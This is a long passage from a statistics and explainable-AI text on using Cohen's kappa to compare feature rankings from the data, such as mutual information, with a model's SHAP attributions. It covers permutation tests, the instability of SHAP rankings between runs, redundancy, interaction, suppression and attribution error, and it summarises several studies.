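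Chikina and Sealfon (2014), in *Increasing Consistency of Disease Biomarker Prediction Across Datasets*, provide a better model. They compared the top 5% of genes in different studies of multiple sclerosis, and rejected the plain hypergeometric probability because genes are correlated and some are likelier than others to reach a top list. Instead they shuffled the patients' labels in each dataset and reran the whole ranking. Adapted to a comparison of data and model, the test goes like this:

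1. Calculate kappa for the real lists.
2. Shuffle the labels among the examples, leaving each example's features as they are. Recalculate the data-level statistic and keep the top k. Do this for 20 different shuffles.
3. Make 20 new shuffles. For each one, retrain the model on the shuffled labels, recalculate the attributions and keep the top k.
4. Compare each list from step 2 with each list from step 3, which gives B = 400 values of kappa.
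5. Count the values that are at least as high as the real kappa. If there are b of them, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1).

Adding 1 in the last step prevents a p-value of zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify. *Network Based Consensus Gene Signatures for Biomarker Discovery in Breast Cancer* applies a similar correction after drawing 100,000 random gene lists. Pairing each of 20 lists with each of 20 others saves a lot of retraining, but the 400 resulting values are less informative than values from 400 separate pairs would be, because they share lists.

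The two levels need different shuffles because some words will correlate with any set of shuffled labels by chance. If both levels use the same shuffle, mutual information and an overfitted model will both pick up those words, and the lists will agree even though there was nothing to learn. A shared shuffle is right for the stricter test of whether the real lists agree more than two methods would just from fitting the same chance correlations.

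Chikina and Sealfon's results also show that a chance-level overlap doesn't prove that two studies lack a common signal. Across 120 pairs of multiple sclerosis datasets, the p-values were spread about evenly between 0 and 1, as they would be for unrelated lists. Either the studies had no common biological signal or they were too noisy to reveal it. When the researchers corrected each dataset separately for hidden sources of variation, such as differences in the mix of blood cells, the number of significant overlaps doubled, so noise had hidden at least some of the agreement.

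### Testing many list lengths or many models

Choosing k after seeing the results makes chance agreement more likely to look significant. When two rankings of 20 features are unrelated, their top-three lists share at least two features 4.6% of the time, and their top-six lists share at least four 3.7% of the time. Someone who tries both lengths and reports the better result will find a "significant" overlap 7.5% of the time. The film-review lists share four words at k = 6 (p = 0.04) but only two at k = 5 (p = 0.37), so reporting only k = 6 would hide how much the result depends on the choice of k.

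Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of lengths is safe but too strict, because the top-five and top-six lists from the same rankings are nearly identical. Geneticists have a method that tests the overlap at a grid of cut-offs. *Drug repositioning for pan-cancers of the digestive system* uses it with the Benjamini–Yekutieli adjustment, which limits the share of false findings even when the tests depend on one another. A permutation test offers a simpler solution, because it can cover all the lengths of interest in a single test. The analyst averages kappa over those lengths, does the same for every shuffled pair, and compares the real average with the shuffled ones.

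Comparing many models also makes a chance overlap more likely. If the word lists from ten models are unrelated to the data-level list, there is a 53% chance that at least one of them will share three or more of its five words.

### Rankings that change between runs

The null distribution gives the kappa values expected when the two lists are unrelated. A low kappa can also come from two lists that are closely related but noisy. Both the data-level and model-level rankings change with the sample of data, and the model-level ranking also changes with the random choices made in training and in estimating the attributions.

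The last of these is surprisingly large for SHAP. Exact Shapley values take too long to calculate for most models, so software estimates them from samples, including a sample of background rows whose values fill in for missing features. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated the calculation five times for each prediction, with the usual 100 background rows, and compared all ten pairs of runs. They used five kinds of model on four tables with 8 to 16 features. In one set of runs, they kept the trained model fixed and changed only the random seed of the explanation. In another, they changed the training seed.

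A neural network gave one loan applicant a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. One run ranked the loan amount, the number of existing credits and the length of the loan as the top three features. Another run on the same model and applicant chose savings, the state of the current account and credit history. The two sets share no features, so with 16 features in total, kappa is −0.23, the lowest possible. The leading features had similar scores, so a little noise was enough to reorder them. This case was unusually unstable, and for the median applicant in that dataset, the same three features were in the top three in at least four runs out of five.

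The table shows results for the same type of network on all four datasets. The dash marks a figure that Hwang and colleagues don't report.

| Dataset | Examples | Features | Pairs of runs with a different top feature | Pairs with a different top-three set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 5.9% | 30% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | – | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 42.9% | 49% |

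More background rows reduced the disagreement. On the last dataset, increasing the sample from 100 rows to 1,600 cut the share of pairs with a different top three from 49% to 19%. Training generally caused more disagreement than the explanation on the two small datasets, while the explanation caused more on the two big ones.

Hwang and colleagues also tried a medical dataset with 278 features, where each explanation could give a non-zero score to only ten. Two SHAP runs on the same patient had an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.35 between their sets of ten, which means a kappa of about 0.5 at most. Any comparison with a data-level list would be affected by this variation between runs.

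These figures are for single predictions. A global ranking averages over thousands of predictions, so it should be steadier, although errors from a shared background sample won't average out completely.

Hwang and colleagues used the Mallows model as their null instead of the hypergeometric distribution. The model generates two noisy copies of one true ranking, and the probability of each copy is proportional to q raised to the number of its feature pairs in the wrong order. This is a sensible benchmark for repeated runs, since we expect two runs of one method to give related rankings. But they chose values of q around 0.4 partly because these matched the variation they observed, which makes the benchmark somewhat circular. The benchmark also made little difference for the top three features, because any change in that set counted as exceeding it.

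Changing the training data can make rankings even less stable. In *RoSHAP*, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained cancer classifiers on three random splits of the same gene data. All three predicted their test sets perfectly, but their top three genes by SHAP were different. In a simulation with 600 examples and 1,000 features, only ten of which carried any signal, a single SHAP run ranked four of the ten at the top but gave the strongest of the ten a score of zero. Information gain, another name for mutual information, ranked that feature 259th. A low kappa between two such lists would mostly measure noise. When Xiang and colleagues resampled the data ten times, refitted the model each time and favoured features with consistently high scores, eight of the ten signal features ranked in the top ten.

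### Certifying a top-k list

An analyst can also test whether a list of top features would stay the same with more sampling. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, treat each attribution as an average of random samples, with a standard error. To certify the top feature, they test whether its true score is higher than that of every other feature. An ordinary test would be too optimistic because the feature may have ranked first through sampling error, so their test corrects for this selection. They then move down the ranking and stop at the first feature that fails. With probability at least 1 − α, all the certified ranks are correct, where α is the error rate the analyst accepts. A similar test certifies a top-k set without its order by comparing each member with each feature outside the set.

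The gap between two scores determines the cost. If the individual samples for two features have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and α is 0.05, then separating them takes roughly this many samples of each:

(1.96 / gap)² × (σ₁² + σ₂²)

With standard deviations of 0.1 and a gap of 0.01, the formula gives 768 samples. Halving the gap raises this to about 3,070. The StableSHAP method uses this formula to concentrate its samples on the features near the cut-off, where the ranking is uncertain.

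Goldwasser and Hooker tested the procedures on neural networks for five datasets with 12 to 30 features, explaining 30 inputs from each and repeating every explanation 50 times. When a procedure returned a result, the error rate never exceeded α, but the procedures often certified few ranks. On the German Credit data, the median input had one certified rank at the stricter settings and two at α = 0.2. For more than a quarter of the inputs, the procedure couldn't confirm even the top feature at α = 0.05. An earlier method from *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023), which corrects for every pairwise comparison between features, usually certified even fewer ranks.

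The tests also work for many global scores, including the mean absolute SHAP value. If the model-level top five is certified, a low kappa can't be the result of too few SHAP samples. If the top five isn't certified, the analyst could take more samples or move the cut-off to a larger gap in the scores. However, certification applies to one trained model, and retraining could produce a different list that is just as certain.

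### Comparing agreement between levels with agreement within them

Resampling covers all these sources of noise at once, and it puts them on the same scale as the comparison itself.

1. Draw, say, 100 resamples of the dataset with replacement. On 50 of them, recalculate the data-level statistic and keep the top k.
2. On the other 50, retrain the model with a new random seed, recalculate the attributions and keep the top k.
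3. Average kappa over all pairs of data-level lists, and do the same for all pairs of model-level lists. These are the two within-level values.
4. Average kappa over all pairs made of one data-level list and one model-level list. This is the between-level value.

Step 3 doesn't require a loop over pairs. If p_f is the share of M lists that contain feature f, the formula of Nogueira and colleagues for lists of length k becomes

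κ_within = 1 − (M/(M − 1)) × Σ p_f(1 − p_f) / (k(1 − k/n))

They also derive a confidence interval for this value and a test of whether one method is more stable than another. Their interval treats the features as fixed and the runs as a sample. This suits the purpose here better than the usual interval for kappa among human raters, which often treats the rated items as a sample from a larger population.

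The within-level values limit how high the between-level value can be. Let q_f be the share of model-level lists that contain feature f. Two data-level lists then share Σp_f² features on average, two model-level lists share Σq_f², and one of each shares Σp_f q_f. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the last sum in terms of the other two,

κ_between ≤ √(κ_data × κ_model)

Psychologists use the same square root to correct a correlation between two unreliable tests.

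Suppose the within-level values for 20 words and lists of five are 0.6 for the data and 0.5 for the model. The ceiling on the between-level value is then √(0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.55. A between-level value of 0.45 is 82% of that ceiling, so most of its shortfall from 1 comes from instability within the levels. A value of 0.10 would be only 18% of the ceiling, which would suggest a real difference between data and model. If the within-level values were 0.2 and 0.1, the ceiling would be 0.14, and we could conclude almost nothing about data and model from a between-level value of 0.10.

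Lists with exactly these values are easy to construct. Each data-level list contains two fixed words and three drawn at random from a group of six. Each model-level list contains the same two fixed words and three drawn at random from a group of eight, which includes five of the six. These rankings are closely related, and kappa averages 0.45. Yet 27% of single pairs would share only two words and have a kappa of 0.20, like the original film-review lists. Only 20% would share the four or more words needed for significance, so a test on one pair of short lists would miss this relationship four times out of five.

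The ceiling depends on several assumptions:

- All the averages use the same n and k, and enough resamples to be accurate. A single pair of lists can land above the ceiling by luck.
- The two levels use separate resamples. If they share them, they also share accidents in the data, which can push the between-level value up.
- Resampling imitates the variation that new data would bring. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, so its rankings may be less stable than those from a full new dataset.
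- Differences within a level are noise. Two retrained models can rely on different features, and then both lists may be correct.

The last assumption matters most when the question is about one particular model, such as one already in use. The analyst should then keep that model fixed and repeat only the attributions, because other models' lists are irrelevant.

High agreement within a level doesn't make a list correct, either. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the 100 random background rows with 100 cluster centres that summarise the training data, SHAP became much more repeatable. But on the Give Me Some Credit data, 78% to 90% of the resulting top-three sets differed from those calculated with the full training data. For the decision tree, 89% differed, compared with 6% for ordinary random samples. Rules of thumb for stability are no safer than those for kappa in general. *A Hybrid Ensemble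 Feature Selection Design for Candidate Biomarkers Discovery* (2021) follows Kuncheva in treating anything above 0.5 as high, but 0.5 is in the middle grade of the scale Nogueira and colleagues borrow from Fleiss.

### A ranking of 17 security risks

Kappa calculated from a short list can be too imprecise to distinguish weak agreement from chance. The security organisation OWASP publishes a list of the ten most important risks for software built on language models, based largely on a survey of practitioners. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) ranked 20 candidate risks by how often they occurred in 6,639 public incidents and compared this with the experts' ranking. Weighted kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, which includes the value of zero expected by chance.

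Only 17 of the 20 risks had usable incident data. If the weights are the squared differences in rank, weighted kappa equals Spearman's correlation. Its standard deviation for unrelated rankings is also 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.25 for 17 risks, so a kappa of 0.20 is less than one standard deviation above zero. With about 100 risks, the same value would be two standard deviations above zero.

The incident ranking itself was also unreliable. Language models had sorted the incidents into categories, and only 31% of their labels for one risk, the exposure of hidden instructions, were right. After Lambros and Wilson allowed for such errors, the possible ranks for most risks spanned ten or more places.

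Because the interval includes zero, they conclude that agreement is weak. But it also includes 0.57, which would be respectable agreement for rankings this noisy, so the data can't show whether agreement is weak or moderate.

Some individual disagreements are clearer than the overall figure. Experts ranked prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into a model's input, first or second, but it ranked 12th by incidents, with a range from 4th to 18th. Misinformation ranked 2nd by incidents and 13th by expert opinion, and Lambros and Wilson give a 99% probability that it falls in different thirds of the two rankings. That probability depends on how well the categories are measured, and many of the misinformation incidents come from a set of news reports whose labels nobody had checked for accuracy.

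## Why data and model can rank different inputs

If kappa is still low after the checks for chance and unstable rankings, the features most associated with the label really do differ from those with the largest attributions. Both lists can be correct, because some features affect the label only in combination with others (interaction), some duplicate one another (redundancy), and some help a model only by cancelling noise in another feature (suppression). The remaining cause is attribution error, where the attributions don't match how the model uses its features.

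### Interaction

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label y is their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Whether x₁ is 0 or 1, y is 1 half the time, so x₁ has zero mutual information with y. The same is true of x₂. Together, x₁ and x₂ determine y, so their joint mutual information with y is 1 bit.

A model that has learned XOR perfectly outputs 1 for the input (1, 0), and its average output is 0.5. If SHAP reveals x₁ first, the expected output stays at 0.5, and revealing x₂ then raises it to 1, so x₂ gets a credit of 0.5. In the opposite order, x₁ gets the 0.5. SHAP averages the two orders and credits each feature with 0.25. For every input, each feature's credit is either 0.25 or −0.25, so both features have a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.25, while any irrelevant feature has a value of zero.

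With 18 irrelevant features and k = 2, the model-level list contains x₁ and x₂. At the data level, each of the 20 features has zero mutual information with the target, so sampling noise determines the ranking, and there is an 81% chance that neither x₁ nor x₂ is in the top two. Kappa would then be −0.11, even though the model is perfect and its SHAP explanation is correct.

In real data, at least one of the interacting features usually has some mutual information with y on its own, because exact cancellation requires balanced inputs. If x₂ is 1 in 60% of cases, x₁ has 0.029 bits of mutual information with y, although x₂ still has none.

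Models also differ in the interactions they can represent. A logistic regression can't learn XOR from x₁ and x₂ alone, but a decision tree can. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compares SHAP rankings from four tree-based models and a logistic regression trained on each of 24 datasets, using only test cases where all five models predicted the same class. Spearman's correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. In 77% of all comparisons, the two models' top three features differed by at least one. On census income data, the tree-based model XGBoost consistently ranked marital status, relationship and occupation highest, while the logistic regression ranked education, sex and age highest.

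The size of the gap is uncertain. The study used one algorithm to calculate SHAP values for the trees and another for the logistic regression, which may account for some of the gap. When both were explained with LIME, on five datasets, the gap fell from 0.26 to 0.08, although LIME's own linear approximation would also shrink it. The trees were also slightly more accurate, with an average accuracy of about 0.82, compared with 0.79 for the logistic regression.

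In a second experiment, Thackshanaramana trained the models on identical data splits. Two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of 1.00, while XGBoost and logistic regression averaged 0.37. Thackshanaramana treats this as the central result because it seems to rule out random variation in training. But the perfect correlation probably comes from comparing two identical models, since *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) found that XGBoost ranks features identically for every seed unless it samples rows or columns at random.

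The paper also gives a theorem under which the gap between trees and linear models persists even with unlimited data, unless the true relationship has no interactions. A curved effect can also create a gap, because a tree-based model can learn a squared term like the one in Kim and colleagues' example, while a linear model gives that feature no weight.

Mutual information would detect that curved effect, but both it and a linear model miss a pure interaction. The list of important features from the data can therefore agree with the list from a linear model while both leave out features that matter.

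### Redundancy

Suppose x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and y = x₁. Each feature has 1 bit of mutual information with y, so they tie when ranked by mutual information in the data. A model could use x₁ alone, x₂ alone or the average of the two, and its predictions would be the same. If SHAP fills in missing features from randomly chosen rows, the mean absolute SHAP values of x₁ and x₂ are 0.5 and 0 for a model that uses only x₁, 0 and 0.5 for one that uses only x₂, and 0.25 each for one that averages them.

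When two features are copies of each other and the model uses only one, the other drops off the model's list and a weaker feature takes its place. In the worst case, the top five features in the data are all copies of one feature, and the model uses only one of them. The two top-five lists then share one feature, and with 20 candidate features, kappa is 0.07.

Caraker and colleagues prove that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. They call a ranking faithful if it follows the model's attributions, stable if it is the same for every retrained model, and complete if it orders every pair without ties. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are strongly correlated, and retraining can produce one model that relies more on x₁ and another that relies more on x₂. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say x₁. If the ranking is also stable, it puts x₁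 first for both models, so it is unfaithful to the model that relies more on x₂.

The theorem applies to a comparison between data and model. A data-level ranking is stable because it doesn't depend on the model, and it is complete unless some scores tie. It therefore can't match the order of such features in every retrained model.

Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on 569 breast-cancer cases with 30 features to find out how often the order of importance changes. "Worst perimeter" and "worst area" had a correlation of 0.98, and their SHAP order flipped 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the order were random. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, flipped only 2% of the time because one feature was clearly more important. In data on 32,581 loans, three pairs had correlations of at least 0.5, but none was unstable. A high flip rate requires similar importance as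 well as high correlation.

They also surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 models on each and checking every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair changed order in more than a tenth of the models. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

These figures overstate the effect on kappa. In the main breast-cancer experiment, each model had its own split of the data, and 37% of all pairs were unstable. When all the models used the same training and test data, 23% were unstable. Kappa also ignores order within a list, so a flip affects it only if a feature moves across the cut-off.

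The type of model affects how much redundancy lowers agreement. Lasso, a linear model that sets many weights to zero, tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. A random forest trains its trees independently, so credit evens out across the group as trees are added. In boosted trees, each tree corrects the errors of earlier ones, so the feature that enters first keeps an advantage. A simplified theory predicts that, at a correlation of 0.9, the leading feature appears in 5.3 times as many splits as the other. The measured ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. On the same data, a data-level list should therefore match a random forest better than it matches Lasso.

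Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, so that nearly identical features get roughly equal values. But even with averages over 25 models, the two breast-cancer features switched order 30% of the time.

### Suppression

A feature can help a model even if it contains no information about the label on its own. Suppose one microphone records speech plus traffic noise, x₁ = s + d, and another records only the noise, x₂ = d. The label is the speech, y = s, so the correct model is x₁ − x₂. Let s and d be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then x₂ has zero correlation and zero mutual information with y. x₁ alone has 0.5 bits of mutual information with y, because it determines s when it is 2 or −2 and gives no information about s when it is 0.

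Both features have a mean of zero, so their SHAP values in this linear model are x₁ and −x₂. When s and d are both 1, these values are 2 and −1, which sum to the output of 1. Over the four equally likely cases, each feature has a mean absolute SHAP value of 1, so x₂ ties with x₁ as the model's most important feature even though it has no association with the label. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

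*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a similar problem with normally distributed noise. SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients, plain gradients and permutation importance all assign importance to the suppressor. If the informative feature has a weight of 1, the best linear model gives the suppressor a weight of −cσ₁/σ₂, where c is the correlation between the noise in the two features, σ₁ is the standard deviation of the noise in the informative feature, and σ₂ is that of the noise in the suppressor. If c = 0.8 and σ₁ is three times σ₂, the suppressor's weight is −2.4.

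Wilming and colleagues warn that such weights could make a suppressor look more than twice as important as the informative feature. Part of the difference comes only from units, and in this problem the suppressor's SHAP values always have a smaller standard deviation than the informative feature's. In a larger model, though, a suppressor could easily outrank weakly informative features and displace them from the list.

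Researchers disagree about whether giving credit to a suppressor is a mistake. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically dependent on the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) calls methods that violate this rule "suppressor attributors". By this standard, SHAP is wrong to credit the second microphone. But shuffling that microphone's recordings would give a quarter of the model's predictions the wrong sign, so it belongs on a list of features the model uses.

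A few methods in Wilming and colleagues' analysis gave the suppressor a score of exactly zero. One multiplies each weight by the feature's correlation with the label, and another takes the covariance between the feature and the model's output. Both scores include associations in the data, so lists based on them will tend to agree with a data-level list by construction.

The data-level search could instead score features jointly. Once x₁ is known, x₂ adds 0.5 bits in the microphone example and 1 bit in the XOR example. Scoring every combination is difficult, however, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs.

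### Attribution error

Suppose a model's output is min(x₁, 1) + 0.1x₂, and the input is x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1. The output doesn't change with x₁ when x₁ is above 1, so the gradient is 0 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂, and a ranking by gradient puts x₂ first. But setting x₁ to zero would lower the output by 1, while setting x₂ to zero would lower it by only 0.1. If x₁ is also the better predictor in the data, the data and model rankings will disagree because the model ranking is wrong.

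Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, looked for errors of this kind in neural networks that told photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. They used 4,800 pictures of each and made three versions of the dataset:

- In the confounded version, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped to predict the class.
- In the balanced version, half the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it was uninformative.
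- In the plain version, no picture had a watermark.

The performance measure was AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture. Networks trained on the confounded version scored 0.92 on similarly confounded pictures but only 0.79 on balanced ones, so they had come to rely on the watermark. Networks trained on the balanced version scored about 0.89 on both.

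The attributions barely reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues used five methods, including integrated gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP. They divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark's position by the average for the whole picture. The ratio was around 2 when the test picture had a watermark and around 1 when it didn't, however the network was trained. The watermark's presence explained 45–67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the training data were confounded or balanced explained only 2–3%.

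Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions mainly follow visual salience, such as bright areas and sharp edges. The attributions gave the watermark the most importance in networks that had never seen one in training. Some of that importance may be accurate, because the watermark did affect these networks' output. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test pictures had a watermark.

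Clark and colleagues found stronger evidence when they reversed the brightness scale, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black, and retrained the networks. The pictures looked the same and performance barely changed, but with three of the five methods, a watermark now mostly lowered the importance of the area it covered.

A linear model shows how this can happen. If a pixel has a weight of 1 and a brightness of 0.9, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give it an attribution of 0.9. If the brightness scale is reversed, the same pixel has a value of 0.1 and a weight of −1, so its attribution is −0.1. The prediction is identical, but the zero baseline now represents a white picture instead of a black one. Part of the salience effect may therefore come from the choice of baseline. Text models have the same problem because a zero baseline for word counts gives an absent word an attribution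 of zero, even if its absence makes the prediction less favorable.

The study covers one kind of network and compares whole regions of pixels, so its percentages may not apply to tables or text. But it shows that a strong attribution to a known shortcut is weak evidence that the model learned the shortcut. Confirming that the model learned it requires an experiment on the model, such as changing the test data, which revealed the drop to 0.79.

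### True to the model or true to the data

There are two common ways to fill in the missing features in a Shapley calculation. Let S be the known features, R the rest and v(S) the model's expected output when only S is known:

- Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)], where the values of R come from randomly chosen rows, whatever the known features are.
- Observational, also called conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], where the values of R are ones that occur together with the known features.

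When features are independent, the two versions give the same answer. The table compares them on the toy examples, with a model that uses only x₁ in the redundancy case.

| Example | Feature | Mutual information (bits) | Mean absolute value, interventional | Mean absolute value, observational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | x₁ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| | x₂ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Redundancy | x₁ | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
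| | x₂ | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Suppression | x₁ | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| | x₂ | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The observational version agrees better with the data for redundancy and suppression. An unused copy gets half the credit because knowing its value also gives the value of the feature the model uses. The suppressor gets less credit because knowing the noise alone gives no information about the speech. More generally, revealing one feature alone changes the observational expectation according to that feature's association with the model's output. In an accurate model, this association is close to the feature's association with the label, so the attribution already contains something like a data-level statistic.

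Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the interventional version because, in their view, dropping a feature from a model is an intervention. Lundberg and Lee had justified SHAP with the observational version and used the interventional one as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was conceptually right and that attempts to improve it were flawed.

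In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used health data on 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. They left out body mass index, so its interventional Shapley values are zero. Its observational values aren't, because body mass index is correlated with the model's inputs. Observational values could therefore help an auditor find out whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature such as ethnicity, but they would mislead an analyst who wants to know whether a classifier uses the word "Spielberg".

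Like permutation importance, the interventional version tests the model on impossible inputs. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives the example of a census record that combines "never married" with "husband". *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) rejects the interventional version for this reason. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both versions, including that the observational one requires a further model of how the features are related.

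*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) proposes a compromise that keeps the interventional approach but evaluates the model only on realistic inputs. The name "interventional" can mislead, because the method changes the model's inputs and ignores causal relationships between features in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses "causal" for versions that include those relationships.

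Chen and colleagues think the right version of Shapley values depends on the question. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much more when they used the interventional ranking. But for a linear model, setting a feature to its mean changes the output by exactly the size of its interventional Shapley value, so the test was almost certain to favor that ranking.

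Their other, more informative experiment took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. With a Lasso model, they found more of the 40 genes by ranking on observational values than on interventional values. They got similar results from interventional values by switching to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated features. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while the observational calculation took six hours. An analyst who wants to learn about the data may therefore find it easier to change the model than the attribution method.

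Observational values don't remove the problem of flipped rankings either. For the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, where every feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the interventional values at the input (1, 1, 1) are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ are normally distributed with correlation ρ, and x₁ is independent of both, the observational values of x₂ and x₃ are 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. At ρ = 0.8 these are 2.4 and 2.6, closer together but in the same order. A retrained model with the two weights swapped would still reverse that order. Caraker and colleagues prove a similar result for features with equal causal effects.

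In *ExplainerPFN*, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) estimate Shapley values from only a table of inputs and predictions, for outsiders who can't query the model. They point out that models with identical predictions can have different Shapley values, as the redundancy example also shows, so they aim to be true to the data. Agreement between such estimates and a data-level list is therefore little evidence of which copy of a feature the model uses.

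*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that every paper name the version it computes. The interventional version is usually better for comparing data and model, because the observational version builds in some of the agreement that kappa is supposed to measure.

### When the lists should agree

Kappa should be high when features are nearly independent, their effects are additive and the model is accurate. Suppose y is a sum of terms βⱼxⱼ plus noise, the features are independent and normally distributed, and the model has learned the correct weights. The SHAP value of feature j is then βⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ), where μⱼ is the feature's mean. The mean absolute SHAP value is proportional to |βⱼ|σⱼ, where σⱼ is the feature's standard deviation. The feature's correlation with y is βⱼσⱼ/σ_y, where σ_y is the standard deviation of y, and for normal variables mutual information rises with the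 size of the correlation. Both rankings therefore depend only on |βⱼ|σⱼ, so kappa is 1.

For example, suppose three features have weights of 3, 2 and 1 and standard deviations of 1, 2 and 1, and the noise has a variance of 10. The mean absolute SHAP values are 2.4, 3.2 and 0.8, and the mutual information is 0.21, 0.42 and 0.02 bits. Both measures rank the second feature first and the third feature last.

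Many researchers treat attributions as findings about the data. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 papers, mostly from business research, that used SHAP or LIME. They judged that 42.5% of the papers did this, although the share was 16% in leading journals. To test the practice, they simulated 81 datasets with different numbers of features, correlations, curved effects and interactions. For each dataset, they chose the most accurate model and compared its ranking of features by mean absolute SHAP value with the ranking from applying SHAP to the true formula.

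Spearman's correlation between the two rankings was high on average but fell to about 0.5 for the worst datasets. Correlation between features reduced agreement the most, while curved effects and interactions reduced it less. The finding about curved effects and interactions doesn't apply to a comparison with mutual information. Wang and colleagues applied SHAP to the true formula, so an interaction raised a feature's score in both rankings. Mutual information would have missed some of those features, so agreement with an ordinary data-level list would probably have been lower.

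The independence condition fails most often. Of the 77 datasets that Caraker and colleagues surveyed, 71 had at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. Correlation doesn't always change the ranking, as the loan data show, but it makes agreement depend on which of several similar features the model happened to use.

The data and model rankings can differ even when effects are additive, features are independent and the model is perfect. Suppose one word occurs in half of all reviews and adds 1 to a score, and another occurs in 1% of reviews and adds 10. The common word has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.50 and the rare word 0.20, so the common word ranks first in the model. But the rare word accounts for about four times as much of the variance in the score, so it ranks first by correlation. Correlation gives more weight to rare, strong effects than the mean absolute SHAP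 value does. Using the root-mean-square SHAP value instead would remove this particular disagreement.

Accuracy is necessary but doesn't guarantee agreement. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, more accurate models had SHAP values that better matched the true direction of each feature's effect. But models with similar accuracy could rank features very differently. The researchers compared ten models per dataset, with accuracies within three percentage points of one another, and found one feature that ranked first in one model and eleventh out of 20 in another.

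Comparing such models can help show when an attribution is a poor guide to the data. Across the datasets, agreement between the models' SHAP rankings correlated at 0.79 with how well SHAP recovered the true ranking, while agreement between their predictions correlated at only 0.09. An analyst with a low kappa could therefore train several comparable models and compare their SHAP rankings. If the rankings differ widely, several models probably fit the data equally well, and a low kappa for one of them doesn't mean it learned something wrong.

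## What published comparisons of the two levels found

Published comparisons of data-level and model-level importance mostly report how many features two lists share, or where a few leading features rank, rather than Cohen's kappa. Some give enough numbers to calculate kappa. The kappas below do not appear in the papers and were calculated from their published figures.

### What the studies compared

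The 3D-printing study, *Automated Data Engineering and Feature Selection*, compared mutual information with SHAP values from a random forest, using data from 217 prints, about 40% of which warped. Sensors recorded vibration in two directions, sound, and the bending of the print bed. The researchers summarised each signal with seven statistics, such as its mean, peak and standard deviation. Those 28 features and five others, including the plate temperature and the material's density, made up the full set of 33. The forest probably used only 29 because it left out one statistic for each signal.

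Zhao, Chen and Su (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?*, studied groups of language models that solve problems together. Using 44,780 attempts at questions in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, they trained classifiers to predict from 245 features whether a group's final answer would be right. Most of the features measure how uncertain the models were about the next token at different stages of the work. A few record whether a single model working alone answered the same question correctly. At the data level, they ranked the features by chi-square and by mutual information. At the model level, they used the importance scores of a random forest and the coefficients of a logistic regression. They used SHAP elsewhere in the paper but not in this comparison.

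Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained a logistic regression to detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to make a language model ignore its safety rules. The 105,000 prompts came from 18 datasets. The regression's inputs were 131,072 sparse-autoencoder features, which represent patterns in the internal activity of the language model Llama-3.1-8B as it processes a prompt. Fomin compared how well each feature separated malicious from benign prompts with how much its coefficient depended on any one dataset.

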